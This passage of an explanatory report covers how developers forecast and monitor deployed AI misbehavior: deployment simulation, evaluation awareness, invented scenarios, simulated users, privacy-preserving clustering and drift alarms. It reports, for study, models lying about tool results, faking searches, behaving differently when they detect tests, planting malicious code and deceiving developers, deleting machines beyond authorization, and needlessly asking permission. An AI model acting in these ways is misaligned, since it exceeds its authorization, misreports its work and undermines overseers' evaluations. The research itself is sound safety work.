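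The bound holds only for the mix of conversations that the developer sampled. If a test of 10,000 conversations finds no misbehavior, the overall rate is at most 0.03%. But if only 5% of those conversations, or 500, were requests for personal advice, the model could misbehave in up to 0.6% of advice conversations. If advice then grows to 30% of traffic, the overall rate could be as high as 0.18%. In general, the bound is multiplied by the largest ratio of any segment's new share of traffic to its old share, which is six here.

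A developer that expects advice to make up a larger share of use can test more advice conversations, and 5,000 without misbehavior would lower the bound for that segment to 0.06%. If the tests did find misbehavior, the developer can estimate the new overall rate by weighting each segment's measured rate by its expected share. This works as long as people within each segment keep having the same sort of conversation.

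Reweighting can't help with a context missing from the sample. Its old share was zero, so the ratio of new share to old is infinite, and the test gives no bound on the rate of misbehavior in that context. If the context grows to 2% of traffic, it could add up to two percentage points to the overall rate.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer that already has a popular product can at least test the next model on the real mix of conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced a method for this in June. The research paper, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describes five steps:

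1. OpenAI samples users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details. It keeps each conversation up to the sampled message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Graders count each known kind of misbehavior, and its rate among the replies becomes the forecast.
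5. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

The method is meant to predict the effects of a new model, not of a new context. But because it uses real conversations and checks its forecasts, it also provides some of the best evidence on how much a change in conversations matters.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, dated August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, from hate speech to lying about a tool's results. They made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. They registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release and revised them after it, once they had improved the simulation but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

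### Forecasts and outcomes

OpenAI's usual alternative to deployment simulation is a set of challenging prompts taken from past conversations in which its models misbehaved. Both methods covered nine categories of disallowed content. Across the three releases, rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted 7 (54%).

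Three of the six errors from the challenging prompts concerned extremism. Every model scored perfectly on the extremism prompts, so they couldn't reveal differences between models. In real use, the rate of extremism rose almost eighteenfold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, but it stayed very low, going from about 0.1 to 2 per 100,000 replies. Deployment simulation's only error was predicting that sexual content would become less common with GPT-5.2, when it became more common.

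Predicting the size of a change is harder. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for seven of the 20 categories.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
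| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Some of these forecasts were very accurate. The simulation predicted how often GPT-5.4 would lie about tools to within 5%, whereas assuming the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of three. Across all three releases, OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

Yet across all 20 categories, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that nothing would change. The simulation came closer in 11 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, by a margin well within chance. Its good forecast for lying about tools and its poor one for fabricated facts almost exactly canceled out in that average. Many rates had hardly changed between the two models, so a forecast of no change was hard to improve on. Where a rate did change by a factor of at least 1.5, the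 simulation came closer in 8 of 11 categories. Developers most need to know about these larger changes, but they can't tell in advance which categories will have them.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted that this would almost disappear, but the real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit reliance on the method in its current form.

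Calculator hacking was also the audit's main success. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their audit would have caught it before that release, but this was one fairly common behavior, found in hindsight. Discovering an unknown problem also takes more data than counting a known one. By the 3/*n* rule, the roughly 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations could rule out a rate above 1 in 233,000 for a known behavior. For unknown behaviors, the researchers assumed that the audit would reliably notice one only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten such behaviors, which raised the threshold to about 1 in 35,000.

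### Different conversations or an unrealistic simulation?

A forecast can fail because people talk to the new model about different things or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the product faithfully. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with two comparisons.

In the first comparison, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in conversations from its own deployment and compared the misbehavior rates with those in deployment. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference must have come from the simulation, for instance from a browser tool that worked differently. In the second, they ran GPT-5.4 in the same simulation on conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and from its own, so that only the conversations differed.

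Flaws in the simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is good news for the method, since engineers can improve a simulation but can't control what users will ask.

The second comparison comes close to measuring context change directly, because it holds the model fixed and varies the input. A factor of 2.5 in the worst of 20 categories is noticeable but not dramatic. However, the older set of conversations ended on January 31 and the newer one began only weeks later, on March 12. Both sets also included earlier replies by different models, so part of the difference may not have come from the users.

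Rates also changed while a single model was in use. When the researchers compared weekly rates, the typical variation within one deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, though the largest changes came with new models. This does not establish that context matters more than the model. The weights stayed the same during each deployment, but OpenAI updated its standing instructions and made other adjustments, and the researchers warn that these changes confound the comparison.

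The weekly result is also compatible with a modest effect of context. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, 9 of the 20 rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5, so rates could vary more from week to week than they typically do between models without varying very much. To isolate the effect of users, OpenAI could replay each week's conversations on one frozen copy of the system, including its instructions. The researchers had sampled from the whole previous deployment, but they suggest sampling from the most recent weeks instead.

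### Old public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's traffic, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The team had three GPT-5-series models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these chats.

The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An outside auditor usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Without it, the average error for the categories that depend on reasoning rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

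That is a surprisingly small loss for conversations that were about two years old and came from people using much weaker models. It suggests that many kinds of misbehavior stay roughly as frequent when users and topics change considerably. But WildChat contains only chats, so it can't show whether this also holds when models go from chatting to using tools. And an average error of a factor of 2.44 is too large for a developer that has promised to keep a rate below a fixed limit.

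### Tests that look like tests

Another advantage of real conversations over invented ones is that models may be less likely to detect that they are tests. Models can often detect when someone is testing them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently. A test that a model detects is itself a context, so good behavior there may not carry over to ordinary use.

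To measure this, Williams and colleagues collected GPT-5.2's transcripts from real use, from deployment simulation and from traditional tests of ability and alignment. They asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether each transcript was a test. The copies classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic. Obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py", seemed to reveal most of the tests. Many of the real transcripts mistaken for tests came from people doing schoolwork or informally trying out the model.

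These figures show that GPT-5.2 could recognize a test when asked, but not that it was thinking about being tested during the task. Its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 26.8% of runs designed to tempt it into scheming, 1.2% of runs designed to tempt it into cheating, and none of the runs that tested ability. In real traffic the figure was 0.018%. So test awareness seems to be the biggest problem in the tests that matter most for alignment.

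The advantage of replayed conversations may be shrinking, at least for agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% when its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was given the same tasks. The rate in the original traffic was 0.76%, though that traffic came from a mixture of models. OpenAI found roughly half as many severe problems with Astra as with Sol in these tasks, and the gap was about the same after excluding every case in which either model showed evaluation awareness.

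### Replaying the work of an agent

Replaying a chat requires only text, but an agent's next step depends on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original task. OpenAI can't connect an unreleased agent to live systems, because the agent might cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model invent each tool's responses.

At first the simulation was unconvincing. When a judge saw a real and a simulated version of the same work, it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With these, the judge picked the simulated version as the real one 49.5% of the time, about the 50% expected from guessing.

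OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a forecast, made with this approach, that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without the user's approval, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored its employees' use of Sol, it saw increases similar in size to those forecast. The forecast and the outcome weren't fully independent, because some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an early version of Sol, but the result is still encouraging evidence for the hardest kind of simulation.

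Changes to the simulation can easily prevent the final checking step. According to the system card, OpenAI had published forecasts for GPT-5.5 too, but then changed the simulation so much that it could no longer fairly compare them with what happened.

### What past conversations leave out

Deployment simulation can find a problem only if past conversations can trigger it. Williams and colleagues list several things that could make future traffic differ from past traffic, such as new applications, world events, new outside tools and seasonal habits. They caution that their results aren't evidence that the method would cope with a sudden change in what models can do. For instance, replaying every conversation from 2023 would have revealed little about an agent that can publish blog posts.

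The main study also excluded business accounts and the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. The sample would therefore miss a deployer's new health line or hiring tool even after it had been running for months. The researchers also replayed only one reply per conversation. They say early attempts to simulate more turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates, but a single reply can't show how a user and a model influence each other over several weeks.

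OpenAI says that in its experiments the method also couldn't measure behavior rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times a week in a product that handles a billion messages a week. OpenAI therefore presents the method as an addition to tests that look for rare and severe problems.

### Invented scenarios

The most direct way to test a model in a context that doesn't exist yet is to invent the context. Anthropic's blackmail test invented one for office agents before anyone knew of agents blackmailing people in real use. The later attack on a matplotlib volunteer loosely resembled the test, because an agent put pressure on a person who stood in its way.

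A test scenario can show that a failure is possible, but passing one is little evidence that a model will pass similar ones. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a tempting shortcut on a server that the model had no permission to attack. Astra never mounted a substantial attack on that server, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI warned that Astra's result doesn't establish that it would respect every boundary in real use.

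The UK AI Security Institute then tested Astra in a related simulation, in which a hacking exercise appeared to have been left connected to the internet by accident. In some runs, Astra tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated open-source project and invented identities to deceive the project's developers. It behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

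Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake, the result is much less worrying. The same doubt applies to good results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one scenario. But Astra showed awareness that it was being tested in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on the reasoning setting, and Apollo concluded that the low rates weren't substantial evidence either way.

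Nobody knows what share of real traffic an invented scenario represents, so the institute's 12% failure rate, for example, can't go into a weighted average. People also tend to base scenarios on what they have recently seen. OpenAI built its test after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the institute based its own on recent cases of models attacking real open-source projects. These tests may help prevent a repetition, but they are weaker evidence that anyone can foresee the next failure.

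### Simulated users

A second model can play the user, which makes it easier to test long conversations and unusual users. OpenAI uses simulated users in its tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and measures the share of replies that follow its rules. These conversations can reveal problems that fixed prompts don't. On fixed self-harm prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 (94.5% compared with 91.7%), but with simulated users it did slightly worse (85.6% compared with 86.8%). OpenAI made both tests deliberately difficult, so neither predicts how often the models fail in ordinary use.

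The main doubt is whether simulated users behave like people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, using the same agent. The simulated users varied less and cooperated more than the people did. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. Many also rated the agent more favorably.

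These differences make a simulator least useful for finding failures that depend on how real users behave. A simulator that volunteers all the important facts would hide the kind of failure that occurred in the medical trial, where people left out symptoms. A developer can instruct it to be vague or impatient, but someone would still have to know in advance how real users will be difficult.

Simulated users also represent some people better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on customer-service tasks for an online shop. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated users understated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. Simulated users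 were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A developer that relies on them may therefore get its least reliable results for groups that its other tests already cover badly.

Checking the simulators first doesn't fully solve this. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) examined four sets of tests for simulators. When the researchers made a simulated user give one agent more favorable feedback than the others, the agents' scores and rankings changed, but none of the four sets of tests detected the bias.

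### Trials with varied users

Testing with real participants avoids most of these problems. Seshadri and colleagues' trial in four countries shows that a developer can recruit varied users before a release, and that doing so reveals differences that simulators miss. The medical trial gives an even stronger reason to test with real participants, because the problem didn't show up when the researchers tested the models alone.

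Trials work best for common failures. In the medical trial, a hundred participants would have been enough to show that most chatbot users couldn't name a relevant condition. But if 600 conversations produced no dangerous replies, the true rate could still be 0.5%, which is far too high for a product with millions of users.

The organizers of a trial also decide in advance whom to recruit and usually what to ask them to do, and a change of context can alter both. A shopper asked to return a jacket in a trial won't start telling the agent about a divorce. A trial is therefore a good way to test a context the developer has already thought of, such as a planned launch in Kenya, but a poor way to discover a new one.

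### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives the model to a small group, watches how it behaves, and then widens access. Unlike the other methods, this lets new uses appear that nobody had to imagine first. Microsoft's limited preview of Bing chat, for example, revealed the two-hour conversations before most of the public had access.

Developers now often have their own staff use agents before release. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 Sol and found problems that were more concrete than any forecast. In one case, an employee had authorized the agent to delete three virtual machines. When it couldn't find them in one place, it chose three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI also gave partners a limited preview of GPT-5.6 and said it would continue testing during that period. It required the more capable GPT-6 Astra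 to pass alignment tests before internal use, then restricted that use for an initial period.

However, the first users are rarely typical. OpenAI's engineers don't resemble a lonely teenager or a clerk in a benefits office, and the company says its internal results aren't a direct measure of safety outside the company. The developer also has to measure the right thing at each stage, which the A/B tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update failed to do because they relied partly on users' approval.

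Time is the other limitation. A two-week preview can catch a failure that new users trigger immediately, but not one that develops over months of conversation, or after job applicants have learned how to write for a screening model. A longer preview would catch more of these failures, but it would also delay a useful product and give competitors a chance to get ahead. No preview would be long enough to catch a change like the arrival of married couples in the medical match, which took more than a decade.

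### Can developers anticipate a change of context?

One view is that developers can usually foresee how the context of use will change. Legislatures publish changes to election deadlines in advance. Anthropic knew that its customers would use Claude 4 as an agent, and OpenAI could see from its own traffic that more people were confiding in ChatGPT. In each case the information was available, but the developer lacked an adequate test or safeguard. Developers can also test a model without guessing its exact use, by varying the language, the length of the conversation, the tools and the user's knowledge, and looking for combinations where the model does badly. The results from WildChat partly support this view, since even old conversations with weaker models gave a rough idea of how often many problems would occur.

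The opposing answer is that these changes look predictable mainly in hindsight. A developer that distinguishes 20 languages, 30 tasks, 4 conversation lengths and 5 kinds of user has 12,000 combinations to test, even without counting tools. Bounding the misbehavior rate below 0.1% in each would take 36 million conversations without misbehavior. Some contexts also depend on products, such as OpenClaw, that may not exist yet when a developer tests its model. Other changes happen only because the model is in use, as when people adapt their writing to a model that screens it.

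Much of this disagreement comes from using "anticipate" in two senses. Developers can often foresee what kind of change will come, but rarely when it will come or how large it will be. Knowing the kind is enough to write a test or to make an agent ask before it deletes anything, but forecasting a misbehavior rate also requires knowing the size. The second answer is right about forecasts, but it doesn't excuse a developer that never tested long conversations or tool use.

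A developer that publishes a forecast could state the context it assumed, much as Friedman and Nissenbaum recommended for ordinary software. For example, it might say that the figure comes from consumer chats in March 2026 and excludes business accounts and chats with file attachments. A hospital or bank would then know that the forecast didn't cover its own product.

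## How monitoring after release detects a change

A forecast made before release holds only while people use the model roughly as the developer assumed, so someone has to check after release whether they still do. The developer has the best data for this, because conversations with its own products pass through its servers. But most of these conversations are private, nearly all are harmless, and there are far too many for people to read. Other models therefore do most of the reading, and people look only at what those models flag.

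### Which conversations a monitor sees

A random sample of traffic represents the whole well but includes few conversations from small segments. If 0.1% of conversations are in Swahili, a random sample of 100,000 contains only about 100 Swahili conversations. Even if none of those shows misbehavior, the true rate in Swahili could be as high as 3%. The developer can sample Swahili more heavily and reweight the results, as in tests before release.

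Monitoring can miss problems in a deployer's product, as deployment simulation can, because some traffic never enters the sample. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), the best-known description of a monitoring system, explains how Anthropic summarizes the use of Claude. Its published results leave out business customers, although Anthropic does run Clio on some traffic from other companies' products when it investigates safety problems.

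Clio protects privacy in four steps. A model summarizes each conversation and leaves out private details. Clio then discards any group of similar conversations that comes from too few accounts. A model describes each remaining group, again without private details, and a final check removes any description that still contains them. When Anthropic audited a run on 5,000 conversations, it found no private information in the final descriptions.

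These steps work only as well as the models follow their instructions. *CLIOPATRA* is one later study of how an attacker could extract private information from such summaries, and Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, designed an alternative with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Let *M* be the whole analysis, *x* a set of conversations, and *x*′ the same set with one conversation added or removed. For every set of possible outputs *E*, the guarantee requires

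Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers that the designer chooses. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, one person's conversation can raise the probability of any output by at most about 11%. Urania achieves this by adding random noise to the size of each group and to its keyword counts, then writing the summary from the keywords alone. The price is detail, since the model that writes the summary never sees a conversation.

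A minimum group size protects privacy but makes early detection harder, because it hides a harmful new use while that use is still small. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum size and the final check and lets staff trace results to accounts, but only a few authorized people can see the results.

### Finding uses that nobody listed

Clio looks for patterns that nobody has specified in advance. It turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard method called k-means then sorts the embeddings into clusters. It starts with provisional centers, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats those last two steps until little changes. A model then names the clusters and arranges them in a hierarchy, from broad categories such as "writing assistance" to narrow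 ones such as help with a dark comedy.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they knew, and it put 94% in the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. When Claude first became able to operate a computer, in October 2024, Anthropic used Clio to see what people did with it, because the company knew its tests couldn't have covered everything. Clustering can also reveal harm that no single conversation shows. In one case, many accounts were asking for search keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless in itself, but the accounts turned out to be part of a coordinated spam operation.

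Clusters can also help check other monitors. For each cluster, Tamkin and colleagues compared Claude's rating of how concerning the conversations were with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged them. The two measures broadly agreed (a correlation of 0.71). Where they disagreed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged résumé advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. However, the comparison treated Claude's score as correct, so it couldn't reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers shared.

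Clio is unlikely to find a single extreme case because it needs many similar conversations to form a cluster. It can also miss a problem when people's requests are ordinary and only the answers are bad. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a newer method from OpenAI that starts from users' reactions instead. Models search past conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse, assess whether ChatGPT caused it, and cluster the diagnoses. Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules.

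One user asked for an Excel macro in ambiguous terms, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows. Nobody could be sure this was wrong until the user returned and said the data was gone. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by asking permission to continue, which would have looked polite in any single reply. Sheahan also found that better models make better judges. GPT-5 was more accurate than o3, and o3 was more accurate than o1, which was then only about a year old.

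### Counting known misbehavior

Once a developer knows what misbehavior to look for, it can write a definition and have a grader apply it to every sampled conversation. The monitor then tracks each segment's share of traffic and rate of misbehavior, which together determine the overall rate.

The definition of the misbehavior, the grader and the grader's instructions have to stay the same, or a change in measurement will look like a change in the model's behavior. When OpenAI published its estimates of mental health crises among users, it warned that future figures might not be comparable because its tools would change. A developer that replaces a grader can run both versions on the same conversations to measure the difference.

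People also need to check the labels. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports a human check of labels for the topic and intent of real chats, which found the labels were right 80% to 95% of the time, depending on the category. Labels from three different models matched fairly well on intent and less well on topic, but the paper cautions that this agreement can't replace a human audit.

Sometimes people can't agree either. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), two people judged whether chats from the public WildChat collection had completed the user's task, and they agreed on only 62% of the sample. The model that did the labeling matched one of them on 52% and the other on 39%. After correcting for the deliberately unbalanced sample, the estimates were 72% and 81%. In many of the chats that the model labeled incomplete, the user had no particular task and had typed something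 like "Hi".

A person should investigate when a segment's rate jumps, when an unfamiliar cluster appears, or when the graders' results conflict with the clusters. At Anthropic, designated staff review suspicious clusters, and the company doesn't automatically ban accounts based on a cluster alone.

Some monitors read a model's internal activity instead of its text. Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that translate this activity into words. But in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey wrote on behalf of the company's interpretability team that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

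### A year of feedback on Claude

The most detailed published study of a trend in misbehavior, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), uses both designs. The researchers looked for conversations that could weaken a user's control over their own life, either by leaving the user with false beliefs or because the user handed over moral judgments or important personal decisions to Claude. They called this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do.

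The study used 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, and kept almost 90% of the relevant ones. A larger model then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe", and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That standard is generous on a four-level scale, because a grader could rate every mild case as moderate and still meet it. Such errors would inflate many of the study's results, which count moderate and severe cases together.

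The most common severe problem was the potential for false beliefs, which was severe in 0.076% of conversations. That would be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations a day. Moderate or severe potential for any of the problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of traffic. In one cluster, Claude had written romantic messages word for word over 50 to 100 exchanges, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them.

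Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The proportion graded as having moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June, but stayed below 10%.

Part of the rise occurred because risky topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics. New models may have contributed, since the increase began around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. However, the increase continued gradually for months, whereas a new model alone should have produced a sudden jump. People may also have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude.

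The rise may instead reflect a change in who rates conversations. Suppose 1,000 people rate a conversation each month, and 20 of those conversations (2%) are disempowering. If Claude gets better at coding and 400 people stop rating because they no longer have a bug to complain about, the same 20 conversations become 3.3% of the total. Sharma and colleagues consider this possibility and conclude they can't attribute the rise to any one cause. The rise isn't a clean example of context change, since the model also changed during the year.

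Users gave these conversations more thumbs-up than average, so a monitor that starts from users' dissatisfaction, like the one Sheahan describes, would tend to miss them.

In Hicke and Tomlinson's main data, from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, simple lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of conversations over six months in 2024, while requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. The researchers followed about 12,000 individuals and found that their habits hardly changed. Most of the shift came from new users who behaved differently from the start. A developer that sees a shift caused by new users should test its model with newcomers, whereas a change in existing users' habits would call for tests with long histories.

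### Have the inputs changed?

A developer can also check whether conversations have changed before anyone knows whether the change does harm. Let *P* be the distribution of conversations at release and *Q* the distribution now. A two-sample test takes a sample from each and calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if *P* = *Q*.

One version counts nearest neighbors. An analyst mixes 100 old conversations with 100 new ones and finds each old conversation's nearest neighbor, the most similar of the other 199. Of those 199, 99 are old, so if nothing has changed, about 100 × 99/199 ≈ 50 of the old conversations should have an old nearest neighbor. With *n*₁ old conversations and *n* in total, the expected number is *n*₁(*n*₁ − 1)/(*n* − 1).

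Suppose the count is 68. To find out whether chance could explain it, we can shuffle the labels "old" and "new" at random 1,000 times and recount each time. If fewer than 50 shuffles give 68 or more, the change is significant at the 5% level. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) derives the exact mean and variance of this count, so the shuffling isn't necessary with large samples. The paper tests the method on machine-written text and on models' false statements, but not on changes in user traffic.

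A more established test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), uses average similarities. In the form given in *MMD-Flagger* (2025), with the similarity function written as *s*, it is

MMD² = E[*s*(*A*, *A*′)] + E[*s*(*B*, *B*′)] − 2E[*s*(*A*, *B*)]

where *A* and *A*′ are random old conversations, *B* and *B*′ are random new ones, and E means the average. If old conversations have an average similarity of 0.30 to one another, new ones 0.32, and the two groups only 0.28 to each other, the result is 0.30 + 0.32 − 0.56 = 0.06. With no change it would be close to zero. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) applies similar comparisons to windows of traffic to catch people who are trying to copy a model, since each of their queries can look normal while the whole batch does not.

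Both tests depend on how the embedding represents a conversation, as *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) points out for drift tests in general. An embedding of the topic alone won't show that people have started writing in a panic. The samples should contain only one conversation per user, or one person's 40 similar chats will look like a trend. With a million conversations, either test will find a statistically significant difference almost every week, because no two weeks are exactly alike.

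The opposite failure, missing a real change, is more dangerous. When Arizona shortened the time for voters to confirm their signatures, people kept asking about the deadline in the same words. A test of the inputs would have detected no change, even though the old answer was now wrong.

A measured shift in prompts can still be a useful warning. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) trained 81 small models on WildChat data from particular periods, places or groups of users. They then compared each model with one trained on data from a different setting, using prompts from that setting. The mismatched model lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the user groups differed.

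Prompts differed far more between places than between periods. On a scale where 1 means identical, their average similarity was 0.05 between places and 0.54 between periods. Comparing places can conflict with protecting privacy, and Clio, as Tamkin and colleagues described it, deliberately doesn't support analysis by geography. The 73% figure needs some caution because a model can lose a comparison narrowly and leading models are trained on much more varied data. WildChat's sample is also unusual, with far more heavy users than Copilot had, according to Hicke and Tomlinson.

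### Has the rate changed?

Weekly misbehavior counts go up and down by chance. An alarm that goes off only for a very bad week will miss a moderate rise that lasts, while one that goes off for every slightly bad week will soon be ignored. A cumulative-sum chart deals with this by adding up small excesses over time:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *m* − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the number of flags in week *t* per 10,000 graded conversations, *m* is the normal number, and *k* is an allowance for noise, usually half the smallest rise worth catching. *S*ₜ is the running total, which starts at zero and can't go below it. The alarm sounds when *S*ₜ exceeds a threshold *h*.

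Suppose a segment normally has 20 flags a week and the developer wants to catch a rise of 6, so *m* = 20 and *k* = 3. The developer sets *h* at 20. After week 4, the true rate rises to about 28 flags a week.

| Week | Flags (*x*ₜ) | *x*ₜ − *m* − *k* | Running total (*S*ₜ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | 25 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 19 | −4 | 0 |
| 5 | 27 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 29 | 6 | 10 |
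| 7 | 26 | 3 | 13 |
| 8 | 31 | 8 | 21 (alarm) |

None of these weeks would have stood out under a common rule for single weeks, three standard deviations above normal, which here means more than 33 flags. The chart also suggests that the change began around week 4, when the total was last at zero. Someone can then check for possible causes at that time, such as a product launch, a news event or an update to the grader.

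A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. With these settings, a segment whose rate never changed would set off a false alarm very roughly once in 20 years, so a developer that tracks 1,000 such segments should expect close to one false alarm a week.

### Rare cases and false alarms

When misbehavior is rare, as were the signs of psychosis or mania that OpenAI tried to count, a grader's false flags can outnumber its true ones. Suppose 10 in 100,000 conversations contain a certain kind of misbehavior, and the grader flags 90% of those (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of the rest (its specificity). It will flag 9 true cases and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 is correct.

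Now send the 1,009 flagged conversations to a second grader with the same accuracy. The result depends on whether it makes the same mistakes.

| | True cases flagged | False flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Two graders, unrelated mistakes | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| Two graders, second repeats half of the first's false flags | 8 | 505 | 1.6% |

In the middle row, a person has only about 18 conversations to read, but the system misses one more case. In the last row, the second stage achieves little. This could easily happen if the second grader uses the same model as the first and similar instructions, so it helps to use a different model or give the second stage information that the first one lacked.

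A grader can find most of the responses in a rare category and still be wrong about most of those it puts there. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) reports a test in which only 10 of 1,250 responses belonged at a particular severity level for violent content. The grader found 9 of them, but about four-fifths of the responses it put at that level didn't belong there, though some may have belonged at a neighboring level.

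Missed cases are even harder to count. In the example, the one case the first grader misses is among almost 99,000 unflagged conversations. A person who reads 1,000 of those at random has about a 1% chance of finding it. Developers therefore measure sensitivity on test sets with extra misbehavior mixed in, as Sheahan did, but those sets may not resemble what users do next.

A change of context can also distort the measurement. A developer that knows its grader's error rates can subtract the 1,000 expected false flags from the 1,009 total, divide the remaining 9 by 0.9, and recover the true figure of 10. Suppose a new game becomes popular and people start discussing combat statistics, which lowers the grader's specificity from 99% to 98.9%. The flags rise to about 1,109, and the same calculation gives roughly 120 cases. The chart would show a twelvefold increase in misbehavior even though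 the model's behavior had not changed. The developer should read a sample of the new flags before reporting that the model has become dangerous.

### What conversation logs leave out

Even a perfect grader can judge only what appears in the conversation. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018% they found signs that a user had taken a step they regretted. These are probably underestimates, because someone whose marriage ends after they follow a chatbot's advice has little reason to return and report it. The researchers also judged each conversation separately, so they couldn't track a user across conversations.

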